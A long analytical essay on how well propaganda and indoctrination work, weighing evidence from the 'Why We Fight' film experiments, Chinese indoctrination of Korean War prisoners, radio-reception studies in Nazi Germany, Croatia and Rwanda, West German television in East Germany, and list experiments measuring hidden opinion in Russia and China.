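Some children elsewhere also saw Soviet material. Rautiainen, who started school in 1976 in another town, remembers pupils watching films of happy children in splendid Soviet schools and sports halls. The films stopped when Rautiainen changed schools, and the new teacher held the opposite views. If children in the comparison group saw similar films, the study measures only what the Pirkkala lessons added, and a comparison with children who saw no Soviet material might show a bigger difference.

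The result therefore makes it plausible that a short course can influence adult life, but it is weak evidence that such courses usually do. A second trial could easily find an effect of quite a different size.

### The US Army's "Why We Fight" films

The US Army could run better experiments because it decided which soldiers saw its propaganda. During the Second World War it commissioned the "Why We Fight" film series to explain the war to its recruits. Carl Hovland, Arthur Lumsdaine and Fred Sheffield tested the films and published the results in *Experiments on Mass Communication* (1949). They used questionnaires to compare soldiers who had seen a film with similar soldiers who had not, covering the facts in the film, opinions about the war and willingness to serve.

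When the book came out, its sponsor, the Social Science Research Council, reported that every film the researchers studied in the series added considerably to what the men knew. The films had more limited effects on opinion and little or no effect on motivation. Soldiers who had watched *The Battle of Britain* could explain more about how the Royal Air Force had held off the Germans, but were hardly any keener to fight.

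A government that tested only knowledge would have judged the films a great success. School exams in politics or ideology can mislead in the same way, because a pupil can learn the official account thoroughly without becoming more willing to act for the state.

The soldiers may have had little room to become more motivated. Many already supported the war, and the films gave the others no new reason to risk their lives. Soldiers also fight for reasons that have little to do with ideology, and historians still argue about how much it mattered even to German troops. The experiments show that brief, well-made propaganda can inform people without motivating them, but each film lasted only about an hour, so they can't show what ten years of propaganda in school would do. They also measured motivation by questionnaire, so nobody knows whether the films affected how the men behaved in combat.

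### Effects that grew with time

For one film, the researchers questioned soldiers both soon after the showing and much later. The men forgot facts at the normal rate, but some changes in opinion did not fade, and a few grew. According to *Sleeper Effect In Psychology*, an article on a popular psychology site, soldiers who saw *The Battle of Britain* had little extra sympathy for the British after five days but more after nine weeks.

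Hovland and colleagues called this a "sleeper effect". One explanation is that people at first discount a message because they distrust its source, then forget the source but remember the argument. If the effect were common, indoctrination might seem to have failed when the lessons ended but succeed later.

The sleeper effect, a delayed increase in a message's influence, doesn't seem to be common. Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues (1988), in *In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects*, called it notoriously hard to obtain or replicate. After running 16 experiments, they concluded that it appears under fairly narrow conditions, above all when people take in the message before learning of a reason to distrust it. The American soldiers don't fit this pattern well, because they knew from the beginning that the Army had made the films to influence them. The delayed increases also occurred on only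 some of the opinions measured, and when researchers ask about many opinions, a few will rise by chance.

The more secure finding is that some changes of opinion lasted nine weeks, even though people had forgotten much of the information that led to them. Nine weeks is very short compared with the decades covered by studies of schooling.

### Which soldiers changed their minds

Age, region and similar characteristics made no consistent difference to how men responded to the films, but intellectual ability did, measured by an Army test or years of schooling. Abler men learned more facts. Their opinions changed more than other men's on some questions and less on others. They moved furthest towards opinions that were already more common among able men before they saw the film. Nazi teaching in Germany similarly had its largest effect where antisemitism was already strong.

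One experiment tested whether propaganda works better when it mentions opposing arguments. Soldiers heard either a one-sided or a two-sided case for the same conclusion. The two-sided version worked better on men who initially disagreed with the conclusion, and on abler men whatever their initial view. It worked worst on less able men who already agreed, and may even have made them slightly less sure.

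This suggests that one-sided teaching helps a regime most where people already support it and have little education, and that it is a poor way to win over educated doubters. But the argument was about how long the war with Japan would last, which is a prediction, and people may react differently to messages about their country or religion.

In another experiment, soldiers learned more when they had to take an active part in the lesson. The benefit was greatest for less able, unmotivated men learning difficult material, and close to zero for able, motivated men learning easy material. Compulsory recitation and discussion in schools could therefore help reluctant pupils learn doctrine, though the experiment did not measure whether the soldiers believed what they learned.

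The Social Science Research Council's summary also warns against generalising from a single piece of propaganda. To compare films with radio talks, for example, researchers would need many of each, for the same reason they need many listeners. The warning also applies to Pirkkala, where all the evidence comes from a single handout.

### What Chinese captors did to American prisoners

Unlike the soldiers in the film experiments, American prisoners in Korea did not live among people who supported their side of the war. Chinese troops captured many of them in the winter of 1950–51, and a large number died of hunger, cold and disease before their captors moved the survivors to permanent camps and began to teach them communism. Edgar Schein, an army psychologist who interviewed prisoners on their release in 1953, described the captors' methods in *The Chinese Indoctrination Program for Prisoners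 of War* (1956).

The captors began by breaking up the groups that prisoners might have relied on. They separated officers from other ranks and Black prisoners from white ones, and moved men who became leaders. They recruited informers, which made it dangerous to confide in anyone, and held back many letters from home. Prisoners then had to attend long lectures on the failings of the United States and the merits of communism, and discuss each lecture in small groups until they gave acceptable answers. Men who broke camp rules had to criticise themselves in front of the others.

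Captors usually started with small requests. A prisoner might agree that America had some unemployment, write this down, read it to the group, and later find his statement in a camp newspaper or a broadcast. Prisoners could get cigarettes, fruit or better treatment for cooperating, and solitary confinement or worse for resisting.

Schein found that the Chinese programme for prisoners of war used familiar methods, and was unusual in combining so many of them on people who could not leave. American newspapers called it "brainwashing" and imagined a mysterious new technique.

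### How many collaborated

Estimates of collaboration vary widely because investigators counted different things. The count in the journalist Eugene Kinkead's book *In Every War But One* (1959) included acts as minor as recording a Christmas greeting for enemy radio. Julius Segal, who led a study for the Army, sorted a sample of returned prisoners into collaborators, active resisters and a large middle group who had done neither. A Defense Department committee counted the men who investigators found could be charged with serious offences.

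| Measure | Approximate share of surviving American prisoners |
|---|---|
| Any collaboration, however small (Kinkead) | 33% |
| Collaborators (Segal) | 15% |
| Active resisters (Segal) | 5% |
| Chargeable with serious offences (192 of 4,428 who returned) | 4% |
| Refused to go home (21 men) | 0.5% |

Kinkead's figure helped persuade many Americans that their young men had become soft. The sociologist Albert Biderman disputed this in *March to Calumny* (1963), arguing that much of the supposed collaboration was trivial or unavoidable and that prisoners had behaved no worse in Korea than in earlier wars.

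### Why compliance was not conversion

None of the figures for collaboration measures the rate of conversion. The captors controlled food, medicine and mail, so a prisoner had good reasons to sign a petition he didn't believe in. For example, if 10 prisoners out of 200 became convinced communists and all signed a peace petition, and 30 per cent of the other 190 signed to get better treatment, only 10 of the 67 signatures, or 15 per cent, would come from converts.

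Compliance can lead to belief. In an experiment by Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith (1959), students paid one dollar to tell a small lie came closer to believing it than students paid twenty, apparently because one dollar was too little to justify the lie. The small rewards in the Chinese camps might have worked the same way, but prisoners also faced threats, which gave them an obvious excuse for what they had said. Schein judged the programme fairly successful at getting men to cooperate and preventing organised resistance, but largely a failure at changing their beliefs.

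Refusing to go home is stronger evidence of conversion, because it meant that prisoners gave up family and country after their captors had agreed to release them. But some of the 21 Americans who refused had reason to fear prosecution for what they had done in the camps. Clarence Adams, one of three Black men among them, later gave racial discrimination in the United States as a reason for refusing. Most of the 21 had left China by the mid-1960s.

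Refusals were far more common on the other side. Of roughly 21,000 Chinese prisoners held by the United Nations forces, about 14,000 went to Taiwan instead of returning to communist China. The Americans had given prisoners lessons in the benefits of democracy, but the number who went to Taiwan can't show how many the lessons had persuaded. Many of the men had fought for the Chinese Nationalists before the communists took them into their own army. Anti-communist prisoners also controlled many of the compounds, and they beat and tattooed men who wanted to go home and killed some of them.

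### What remained after release

Most American prisoners returned to a country where communist sympathies could ruin them, and any change in their political opinions was apparently small. Henry Segal, a psychiatrist who helped examine them on release, reported in 1954 that many disliked the Chinese communists but praised what they had done for China. Some thought communism would not work in America but might be good for Asia. Most of these young soldiers probably knew little about China before the war, so they had less reason to doubt lectures about it than lectures about the United States, which they could compare with their memories of home.

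These interviews are weak evidence on how long any change lasted. Nobody had measured the prisoners' opinions before their capture, and soldiers who were never captured might also have come to think that communism suited Asia. The prisoners had spent up to three years learning what to say to their captors, and they had a strong reason to hide any remaining sympathy from the interviewers, who worked for an army that was deciding whom to prosecute.

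## Radio and television propaganda

Chinese captors in Korea could make prisoners attend lectures, but people can turn off a radio or listen to another station. People who already like a government are also more likely to choose its broadcasts, so comparing listeners with non-listeners can make propaganda look more persuasive than it is. Researchers have avoided this problem by using differences in reception that the audience did not choose.

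### Comparing places with good and poor reception

Hills block broadcast signals and distance weakens them, so neighbouring villages can have very different reception. Researchers use a terrain model and each transmitter's position, frequency and power to predict its signal strength in each place. They then compare votes or attitudes in places with strong and weak signals. If reception is otherwise unrelated to politics, the difference is the effect of access to the broadcasts.

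Comparing places with good and poor reception to measure the effect of broadcasts works best in hilly countries such as Rwanda, where hills block the signal in some places but not others. Much of Germany is flat, so reception there depends more on distance from a transmitter. Broadcasters put transmitters near big cities, where people may have voted differently anyway, so researchers have to adjust for population, distance from cities and earlier election results. They can also check whether reception is correlated with votes cast before the broadcasts began, which it shouldn't be.

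Not everyone who could receive a broadcast listened to it. In Germany in 1930, a signal one standard deviation stronger raised the share of households with a radio subscription by only 2.8 percentage points, from an average of 18.9 per cent. The effect on people who listened must therefore have been much larger than the difference between places with stronger and weaker signals.

The design also measures only what broadcasts add to a regime's other efforts, because the regime's schools, newspapers and police also reach places without a signal. It is poorly suited to finding effects decades later, because people move and networks expand. In Germany, for example, the share of people living in areas with good reception rose from 31 per cent in 1927 to 70 per cent by 1934.

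### Radio and the Nazi vote

German radio is an unusually informative case because its political slant reversed abruptly. Broadcasts avoided politics until 1929, when the Weimar government began using radio to defend democracy and kept the Nazis almost entirely off the air. After Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, he spoke on the radio 16 times in the five weeks before the March election.

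Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, compared about 950 districts. Between 1928 and 1930, the Nazi vote grew more slowly where radio was more available. Between November 1932 and March 1933, it grew faster there. The economists used these differences to estimate how the Nazis would have done if nobody had had a radio:

| Election | Slant of political broadcasts | Actual Nazi vote | Estimated vote without radio | Persuasion rate |
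|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 1930 | Against the Nazis | 18.2% | 22.3% | 36.8% |
| March 1933 | For the Nazis | 43.9% | 41.0% | 9.8% |

The reversal is good evidence that the content of the broadcasts mattered. If places with good reception had simply been less inclined to support the Nazis, they should have stayed that way in 1933. Reception also had no significant effect on the Nazi vote in 1928, when radio was still apolitical.

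The persuasion rates, which assume that four voters listened to each subscriber's radio, are not directly comparable. The 1930 broadcasts only had to put people off extremist parties, so a listener who did not vote counted as persuaded. Adena and colleagues cite a rate of 65 per cent for an independent Russian television channel that broadcast a similar negative message about the government's party in 1999. The Nazis had to win votes for one party, and they aimed their campaign mainly at poor workers, who seldom owned a radio. Even so, their rate was close to the median of 8 per cent for China's new textbooks, which pupils studied for three years.

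The 1933 figure may overstate how persuasive the Nazi broadcasts were. It is based on the change since November 1932, when listeners were still hearing the government's case against Hitler. Some of the Nazi gain may have come from the end of those broadcasts rather than the start of pro-Nazi ones.

Some of the other estimates look too large. One implies that a rise of 2.3 percentage points in the share of households with a radio subscription cut the Nazi vote by 4.9 points, so the party would have lost about two households' worth of votes for each new subscription. Germans often listened in groups, and stronger signals also improved reception for existing subscribers, which may explain part of this, but the direction of the effects is still more credible than their size.

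Radio also seems to have helped the Nazis recruit. It had no clear effect on how many people joined the party before 1933, but Adena and colleagues estimate that it persuaded 58 per cent of those who joined soon after the Nazis took control of it. That estimate extrapolates to a country with no radio at all. Party membership had also become useful by then, and some people may have joined because the broadcasts convinced them that the Nazis would stay in power, not because they agreed with them.

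### What listeners already believed

Adena and colleagues also studied antisemitic acts after the Nazis had consolidated power. They counted the letters that people in each city wrote to *Der Stürmer* between 1935 and 1938, and the Jews deported up to 1942, many of whom had been denounced by ordinary Germans. In cities where the radio signal was one standard deviation stronger, people wrote 22 per cent more letters and 21 per cent more Jews were deported. Signal strength had no clear effect on the attacks on synagogues in November 1938, which party officials largely organised.

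These averages combine opposite effects in different places. Among cities where Jews had lived in the fourteenth century, radio increased letters and deportations in those that had attacked Jews during the Black Death. In the others, a signal one standard deviation stronger was associated with 45 per cent fewer letters and 28 per cent fewer deportations. Adena and colleagues suggest that listeners who knew the propaganda was false came to think worse of the regime, and that some may have become more willing to hide Jews.

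If this is right, the broadcasts did more than tell antisemites that they could act without punishment. That signal might have had no effect in tolerant cities, but it should not have reduced hostility there. Deportations may instead have fallen because Jews who heard the broadcasts fled in time, but this would not explain the drop in letters.

The evidence that propaganda works better on people who already lean towards it is stronger than the evidence that it backfires on others. Radio also had more effect where an extreme nationalist party had done well in 1924, so the first finding does not depend on the data on medieval pogroms. The evidence of a backlash in letters and deportations does depend on those data, which come from the article by Voigtländer and Voth that Guinnane and Hoffman have criticised. There were also few letters, averaging fewer than two per city over four years.

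A clearer case of backlash comes from Croatia, where people near the border can pick up Serbian public radio. The two countries' languages are about as similar as British and American English, and the station's official mission includes strengthening Serbian national identity. Serbs and Croats fought a war in this region from 1991 to 1995. In *Cross-Border Media and Nationalism* (2011), DellaVigna, Enikolopov and colleagues used an ordinary radio to test reception in 139 Croatian villages and calculated it for a wider group of 417.

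Villages that could receive Serbian radio gave more votes to extreme Croatian nationalist parties in 2007 and were more likely to have anti-Serb graffiti in the centre. The persuasion rate was 3 to 4 per cent, which here means the share of listeners whom the broadcasts drove towards Croatian nationalists. The moderate nationalist party lost votes in the same villages, so some of these listeners were probably nationalists already.

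Reception of Hungarian radio, which few Croats understand, had no such effect. This makes it less likely that villages with good reception were just more nationalist. DellaVigna and colleagues found a similar pattern in the 2011 election but only limited evidence of it in the 2003 election, for which the data were poorer.

In a street survey, 78 per cent of Croats who could receive Serbian radio said they listened at least occasionally. Many apparently wanted to hear singers from the old Yugoslavia whose music was restricted in Croatia, and also heard the political content.

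In a laboratory experiment reported in the 2012 version of the paper, DellaVigna, Enikolopov and colleagues randomly assigned 80 ethnic Croatian students to hear extracts from Croatian radio alone, or mixed with extracts from either Serbian public radio or B92, a private Serbian station with a more neutral attitude to Croats. Both Serbian stations increased hostility to Serbs, the public one more than B92. Neither changed attitudes to Bosnians or Hungarians. The nationalist content therefore seems to have caused much of the increase in hostility, although being reminded of a former enemy was enough to cause some.

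This research did not measure how the broadcasts affected Serbs, their intended audience. The broadcasts may have strengthened loyalty in Serbia while provoking hostility across the border.

### Radio and ethnic identity in Rwanda

After Hutu extremists killed more than 70 per cent of Rwanda's Tutsi minority in 1994, the new government promoted a shared Rwandan identity through radio, textbooks and compulsory community work to make ethnic divisions matter less. It also made it dangerous to express ethnic prejudice. Critics have argued that any improvement in ethnic relations is a pretence.

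In *Erasing Ethnicity?*, Blouin and Mukand (2019) studied 438 farmers in 52 villages in 2013 and 2014. They compared villages that had a good signal from the official station, Radio Rwanda, with villages in the same district that didn't. They weren't allowed to ask about ethnicity, so they identified Tutsi by their eligibility for a fund for genocide survivors.

One test measured how readily people sorted others by ethnicity. An interviewer showed each farmer photographs of four Hutu and four Tutsi men and read out a neutral statement about each, for example that he liked long walks. The farmer later tried to match the statements to the faces. Someone who thinks of the men as Hutu or Tutsi will tend to match one Tutsi's statement to another Tutsi rather than to a Hutu.

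In villages without Radio Rwanda, about 86 per cent of mistakes were within the same ethnic group. The share was 10 to 13 percentage points lower in villages with it. Random guessing would have produced about 42 per cent, so people in the radio villages still noticed ethnicity a great deal.

Other tests examined how people behaved. Farmers in the radio villages were about 16 percentage points more likely to choose partners from the other ethnic group for a joint task. In a trust game, one player received about a day's wage and decided how much to send to another. The researchers doubled the amount sent, and the second player chose how much to return. When decisions were private, players from radio villages sent 47 per cent more to partners from the other group, but no more to partners from their own.

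In other games, the researchers wrote the decisions on a board for everyone to see. Players from villages without Radio Rwanda sent over 25 per cent more in public than in private, while those from villages with it sent similar amounts either way. Blouin and Mukand take this as a sign that the broadcasts changed private attitudes as well as public behaviour. This is useful evidence against the claim that people were just pretending, but only 242 people played the private game, not all were paired with someone from the other group, and some may have doubted that it was really private.

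Villages that received Radio Rwanda were also more likely to have been in range of RTLM, the station that incited killing in 1994. Blouin and Mukand adjusted for this, and hate radio is an unlikely cause of better relations twenty years later. The results concern attitudes between ethnic groups and don't show whether the broadcasts made people more loyal to the government.

### West German television in East Germany

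Western governments expected their broadcasts to weaken communist regimes. East Germany seemed a clear example, because most of its people could watch West German television, which was more popular than their own. The main area without reception was the Dresden district in the south-east, which was too far from the transmitters and cut off by the terrain.

*Opium for the Masses* (Kern and Hainmueller, 2009) uses a formerly secret survey of 3,564 East Germans, mostly teenagers and young adults, from the winter of 1988–89. People who watched West German television supported the regime about as much as those who didn't. But this comparison is misleading if discontented people were more likely to watch, so Kern and Hainmueller compared Dresden, where most people couldn't receive West German television, with seven other districts.

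About 98 per cent of respondents in the other districts watched West German television at least sometimes, against 32 per cent in Dresden, a difference of 66 percentage points. On a four-point scale, attachment to East Germany was about 0.14 points higher in the other districts. If television caused the whole difference, its effect on people who watched only because they could receive it was:

0.14 ÷ 0.66 ≈ 0.2 points

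Television therefore seems to have made people more attached to East Germany. After adjusting for age, sex and parents' occupations, Kern and Hainmueller estimated that it raised attachment, belief in Marxism-Leninism and agreement with how the regime used its power by 0.19 to 0.26 points. Judging by the spread of answers, this is about a quarter to a third of a standard deviation, similar to the effect of China's new textbooks on trust in government.

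Entertainment is the most likely explanation. Watching West German television raised satisfaction with leisure options by 0.4 points on a five-point scale, and East Germans told pollsters they wanted more entertainment and less politics on their own channels. Programmes about unemployment and crime may also have put viewers off the West, but the evidence for this is weaker. The foreign channels made life under the regime more bearable, so they did not counter its influence as a rival source of information might have.

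All the evidence on people without access comes from one district, Dresden, which creates the same problem as the single municipality in the Finnish school experiment. Dresden resembled the other districts in housing, income and health care, and had voted much like them in 1946, but some unmeasured local grievance could still have made its people less content. Regional patterns in applications to leave the country, however, support the main finding.

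The regime collapsed despite this contentment. In the survey, 78 per cent of respondents said they felt closely attached to East Germany, but the Berlin Wall fell about nine months later.

### When the broadcasts change or stop

The studies in Croatia, Rwanda and East Germany all measured attitudes or behaviour while the broadcasts were still on the air, so they can't show how much of the effect would have lasted afterwards. The German elections provide limited evidence on this. By September 1930, the Weimar government's broadcasts had reduced the Nazi vote share by an estimated 4.1 percentage points. Five weeks after the Nazis took control of the radio, they had gained 2.9 points from it. Adena and colleagues conclude that the earlier effect had been undone, although by these figures the Nazis had not quite recovered the whole loss. Either the effect of the earlier broadcasts faded quickly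 or the new broadcasts outweighed it.

Italian television's political coverage had long favoured Silvio Berlusconi, the media owner and prime minister. Between 2008 and 2012, areas of Italy switched to digital television at different times, which gave viewers about ten times as many free channels. *Telecracy* (Barone, D'Acunto and Narciso, 2015) found that the switch cut the vote for Berlusconi's coalition by 5.5 to 7.5 percentage points, with larger drops in towns with older and less educated voters. Years of slanted coverage had evidently not made these voters' loyalty permanent. However, Italians could vote freely and had always had other sources of news, so their support for Berlusconi may have been easier to lose than loyalty to a dictatorship.

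Voigtländer and Voth studied a much longer period and did not find more antisemitism among the 1930s cohort in places where radio had been more common. Children in towns with few radios heard much the same message at school, so the broadcasts may have added little that was still detectable sixty years later.

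## Whether professed loyalty is sincere and guides behaviour

Most young East Germans told researchers in the winter of 1988–89 that they felt closely attached to their country, but few people tried to save its government when it fell. Some respondents may have hidden their views, and others may have meant what they said without being willing to take risks for it. Researchers have tested for concealment by changing how they ask questions, and have tested commitment by looking at what people do when loyalty requires sacrifice.

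### How list experiments work

A list experiment lets people express a dangerous opinion without revealing it to the interviewer. Researchers divide respondents at random into two groups. Each person in the first group sees the names of three politicians and reports how many they support, but not which ones. The second group sees the same three names plus the president's. Support for the first three should be about the same in both groups, so the difference between the average answers is roughly the share who support the president.

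Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2023), in *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?*, describe a series of these experiments in Russia. In January 2015, people who saw three names supported 1.11 of them on average, and people who also saw Vladimir Putin's name supported 1.92:

1.92 − 1.11 = 0.81

An estimated 81 per cent of respondents supported Putin, while 86 per cent said they did when interviewers asked them directly. The gap could be due to chance.

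The extra privacy makes the estimates less precise. Each Russian survey had about 1,600 respondents, or 800 per group. If the answers have a standard deviation of about 1, the standard error of the difference is:

√(1/800 + 1/800) = 0.05

That standard error is 5 percentage points, so the 95 per cent confidence interval extends about 10 points either way. According to *Errata On Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)*, in a survey of 1,000 people a list experiment is likely to be more accurate than a direct question only if the direct question is wrong by more than 5.6 points.

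Respondents also lose their privacy if they support everyone on the list or no one. Researchers therefore try to choose lists that few people would accept or reject in full. For one Chinese list, researchers asked people how many of four groups they trusted, including both drug users and the police.

### Putin's popularity and the Castro test

When Frye and colleagues repeated their list experiments in 2020 and 2021, estimated support for Putin was 9 to 23 percentage points lower than in direct answers. This gap may not mean that people had become more afraid to criticise Putin, even though Russia had become more repressive since 2015. The researchers had also asked about foreign and dead leaders, whom Russians had little reason to fear criticising.

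| Leader and date | Direct question | List experiment | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putin, January 2015 | 86% | 79–81% | 5–7 points |
| Fidel Castro, 2015 | 60% | 51% | 9 points |
| Putin, June 2021 | 69% | 46–48% | 21–23 points |
| Leonid Brezhnev, June 2021 | 61% | 39% | 22 points |
| Putin, June 2022 | 84% | 63% | 21 points |
| Fidel Castro, June 2022 | 54% | 40% | 14 points |

Artificial deflation, a tendency to undercount items on longer lists, is a more likely explanation than fear for the gap for Putin in 2021. If people who see four names overlook a few that they support, the estimate for the fourth name will be too low even if nobody is lying. For fear to explain the gap, Russians would have to be just as afraid of admitting that they disliked Brezhnev, who died in 1982.

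The gap for Castro gives a rough estimate of this error. Subtracting it from the gap for Putin in June 2022 leaves 7 points that might be due to fear, give or take about 12 points if the two estimates are independent. When Frye and colleagues used lists of everyday statements instead of politicians, the gap was 29 points for Putin and 31 for Castro, so the same subtraction leaves nothing to attribute to fear. They think Putin was probably about as popular as the polls suggested, though they can't rule out that some respondents hid their views.

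Results for the opposition leader Alexei Navalny make it somewhat more plausible that people conceal their views. In March 2021, shortly after his arrest, 22 per cent of Russians openly said they supported him, and the list experiment produced an estimate of 23 per cent. If undercounting lowered that estimate too, Navalny's real support was higher than people admitted.

Russians can also avoid a survey question without lying. The analysis site Re: Russia (2025) reports that in surveys explicitly letting people decline to say whether they supported the war in Ukraine, declared support fell from about 62 per cent in spring 2022 to about 50 per cent in October 2025. The share avoiding the question rose from 31 per cent in the first year to 39 per cent in the latest year. Some of these people may oppose the war, and others may prefer not to think about it.

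### Hidden opposition in China

List experiments have found large gaps in China too. *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (Carter, Carter and Schick, 2024) used online surveys of about 2,000 people in June 2020 and a similar number that November. *Making the List* (Nicholson and Huang, 2022) used an online sample of 1,602 people in 2018, soon after China removed the presidential term limit. *The shadow of social desirability bias* (Li, Lü and colleagues, 2026) compared a 2015 list experiment, conducted face to face with 12,156 people, to direct answers from a similar survey a year earlier.

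| Study | Opinion | Direct question | List experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carter and colleagues | Support for Xi Jinping's leadership | About 95% | 65–70% |
| Carter and colleagues | China's system of government is the best | 85–89% | Just over 50% |
| Nicholson and Huang | Trust in the central government | 90% | 77% |
| Nicholson and Huang | Trust in local government | 72% | 67% |
| Nicholson and Huang | Support for removing the term limit | 60% | 37% |
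| Li and colleagues | Trust in county officials | 38% | 23% |

Carter and colleagues regard their list estimates as upper limits, because people who fear online surveillance may not trust even a list. But they describe no test like the one with Castro, and the gaps between their direct and list estimates are about as large as those that undercounting seems to have produced in Russia. Real support could therefore be higher or lower than their list estimates.

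Differences between groups are better evidence of concealment. When Carter and colleagues asked directly, members of ethnic minorities were more likely than the Han majority to say they supported Xi. In the list experiments, minorities' estimated support was about 20 points lower than that of the Han. Undercounting could explain this reversal only if minorities undercounted much more than the Han did. China represses some of its minorities severely, which gives them a reason to hide their opinions.

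The difference between the gaps in Nicholson and Huang's survey also fits concealment. Trust in the central government was 14 points lower in the list experiment than when people were asked directly, but trust in local government, which is safer to criticise, was only 5 points lower, even though both experiments used the same four other items.

Carter and colleagues' list experiments suggest that fear keeps about 40 per cent of Chinese people from protesting, compared with 8 per cent under direct questioning. This result needs more caution, because the direct question went only to people who had said they wouldn't protest, and it made them choose either fear or support for the government's policies as their reason. In the list experiments, a person could agree with both. Some of the difference may therefore come from the wording.

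Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, combined 30 years of list experiments. In the 21 studies where they expected people to exaggerate their support for an authoritarian regime, direct questions put support 14 percentage points higher on average than the list experiments did. Part of that gap may come from list experiments undercounting support. The average can also hide errors in opposite directions, a problem that *When Sensitivity Bias Varies Across Subgroups* (2024) examines. If a tenth of the population hides its opposition from the police and another tenth hides its support from dissident friends, the two methods will give the same level of support even though a fifth of people lie when asked directly.

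### What concealment means for studies of indoctrination

When some groups exaggerate their support more than others, comparisons between them are biased. Li and colleagues found that, when asked directly, Chinese people with state health insurance or pensions expressed more trust in county officials than people without them. This difference disappeared in the list experiment. A researcher using only the direct answers would have concluded that welfare had increased trust in officials.

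Cantoni and colleagues' study of Chinese textbooks relied on direct questions, but it used difference in differences. Li and colleagues found what they call suggestive evidence that this was one of the methods that brought direct answers closer to the results of list experiments.

Another approach is to measure reactions that people can't easily control. *In Government We Trust* (Huang, Intawan and Nicholson, 2022) timed how quickly Chinese respondents matched the word "government" with words for trust and distrust. Most were faster with the trust words, and this automatic trust was unrelated to the trust they professed. More educated people had more automatic trust but professed less. Schools may have taught them a favourable association that remained after they became more critical. Communist Party members had slightly less automatic trust than non-members, which supports the suspicion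 that many join for their careers.

It is unclear whether quickly associating the government with good words shows loyalty. Carter and colleagues point out that people may do this because they have learned that doing otherwise is dangerous, in which case an automatic habit of caution could be mistaken for affection.

### Kuran and the sudden collapse of support

Kuran, who coined the term "preference falsification", argued that people who privately oppose a regime may stay quiet until enough others have spoken out. How many is enough differs from person to person.

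Kuran used an example of ten people to show how a small change in one person's willingness to protest can lead many others to join. One will protest alone. Two will join once there are 2 protesters, and six others need 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 respectively. The last will never join. With only 1 protester, nobody else moves, and the regime looks secure. If one of the two people who needed 2 protesters becomes slightly braver and needs only 1, a survey of private opinions would find almost no change. But that person now joins, which makes 2 protesters and brings in the next person, and so on until nine of the ten are protesting.

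After the revolution in East Germany, the Allensbach polling institute asked people there whether they had expected it a year earlier. Kuran reports that 76 per cent said it had taken them completely by surprise and only 5 per cent said they had expected it. People would have been surprised if they had been hiding their views from one another, but also if many had changed their minds quickly, or if they had long been discontented and had only just learned that Soviet troops wouldn't intervene. Kuran's theory also predicts that people will exaggerate their past opposition once the regime has fallen, so their later accounts can't show which explanation is right.

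Apparent support can also create real support. In *Endogenous Popularity*, Buckley, Marquardt and colleagues (2022) gave Russians different information about how popular Putin was. Hearing that he was less popular made people less supportive, and list experiments suggested that the change was genuine. A regime that makes everyone profess loyalty may therefore win over some of the people who see it, and lose them when others stop professing it.

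### Propaganda as a show of strength

The political scientist Haifeng Huang offers a different reason why propaganda might work without convincing anyone. Only a powerful state can fill schools and newspapers with slogans that people find tedious or absurd, so people who see them may conclude that resistance is hopeless. Lisa Wedeen described something similar in Syria in *Ambiguities of Domination* (1999), where citizens publicly repeated extravagant praise of President Hafez al-Assad that few believed. By making them repeat it, the regime showed that it could command obedience.

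For *Propaganda as Signaling* (2015), Huang surveyed students at a Chinese university who had taken compulsory political courses. Those who knew the official material better were no more satisfied with the government, but thought it was stronger and were less willing to take part in dissent. This was only a correlation, and students who were already cautious may have studied harder.

In an experiment reported in *The Pathology of Hard Propaganda*, Huang (2018) found that Chinese respondents who read crude official propaganda thought worse of the regime than those who didn't, but were also less willing to protest. People can hide their willingness to protest, but fear of answering honestly probably doesn't explain this result on its own, because it should also have led respondents to praise the government more.

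Propaganda may also discourage people who are neither convinced nor intimidated. *Education, Indoctrination, and Mass Mobilization in Autocracies* (Tetteh and Edgell, 2024) cites a study in which Chinese respondents were less willing to protest if they thought propaganda had made others less willing. This fits Kuran's account, since people are unlikely to protest alone. A course could therefore prevent protests without persuading any pupils, if each pupil believed it had persuaded the others.

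Other research suggests that Huang's theory is incomplete. *How Soft Propaganda Persuades*, an article in *Comparative Political Studies*, reports that emotional nationalist videos in China increased hostility to foreigners, and that the effect lasted at least five to seven days. Viewers were also more likely to sign a petition demanding that Japan apologise for its conduct in the Second World War. So some propaganda does persuade, though signing a petition that the government would welcome involves little sacrifice, and hostility to Japan is not the same as loyalty to the Communist Party.

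Crude slogans could help protesters. *Twisted Tongue* (2025), a study of China's sudden reversal of its COVID policy in December 2022, argues that people can use the central government's words to justify resisting local officials. If so, a slogan would deter challenges to Beijing but encourage complaints against a mayor who ignored it.

The theory may also depend on the type of regime. The Loop's *The dark logic of visual strongman propaganda* describes experiments in Türkiye, Venezuela and the United States, where opposition parties compete in elections. Tetteh and Edgell report that Venezuelans reacted much as Huang's respondents had, becoming less confident in the regime and less willing to protest. All these experiments measured people's stated intentions shortly after they saw a message. Deterrence might fade sooner than the resentment, or disappear once the state looked weak.

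### Why German soldiers fought on

Fighting for the Nazi regime demanded far more than answering a survey does, so the behaviour of German soldiers is a natural place to look for evidence of whether indoctrination produced loyalty strong enough to make people risk their lives. The historian Rüdiger Overmans estimates that 5.3 million German servicemen died in the Second World War, about half of them after July 1944, when Germany had little hope of winning.

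In *Cohesion and Disintegration in the Wehrmacht in World War II* (1948), the sociologists Edward Shils and Morris Janowitz drew on interrogations of German prisoners to argue that soldiers fought mainly for non-ideological reasons. In their view, a soldier kept fighting as long as his small group of comrades stayed together and gave him protection, esteem and affection. Deserters were often men who had never fitted in. Allied leaflets attacking Nazi ideology achieved little, apparently because ideology wasn't what kept most men fighting.

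Shils and Janowitz thought a "hard core" of about 10 to 15 per cent of German soldiers were convinced Nazis who helped hold their units together. Most prisoners continued to say they trusted Hitler until early 1945. In Allied captivity they had little to gain from saying so, except perhaps the approval of fellow prisoners.

Omer Bartov argues in *The Eastern Front, 1941–45* (1985) and *Hitler's Army* (1991) that ideology and savage discipline, rather than loyalty to small groups of comrades, kept German divisions fighting the Soviet Union. The divisions lost men so fast that such groups could rarely survive for long. Soldiers' letters repeated Nazi descriptions of the enemy as subhuman, and many junior officers had grown up in the Hitler Youth. The army also executed around 15,000 of its own men, compared with 48 in the First World War.

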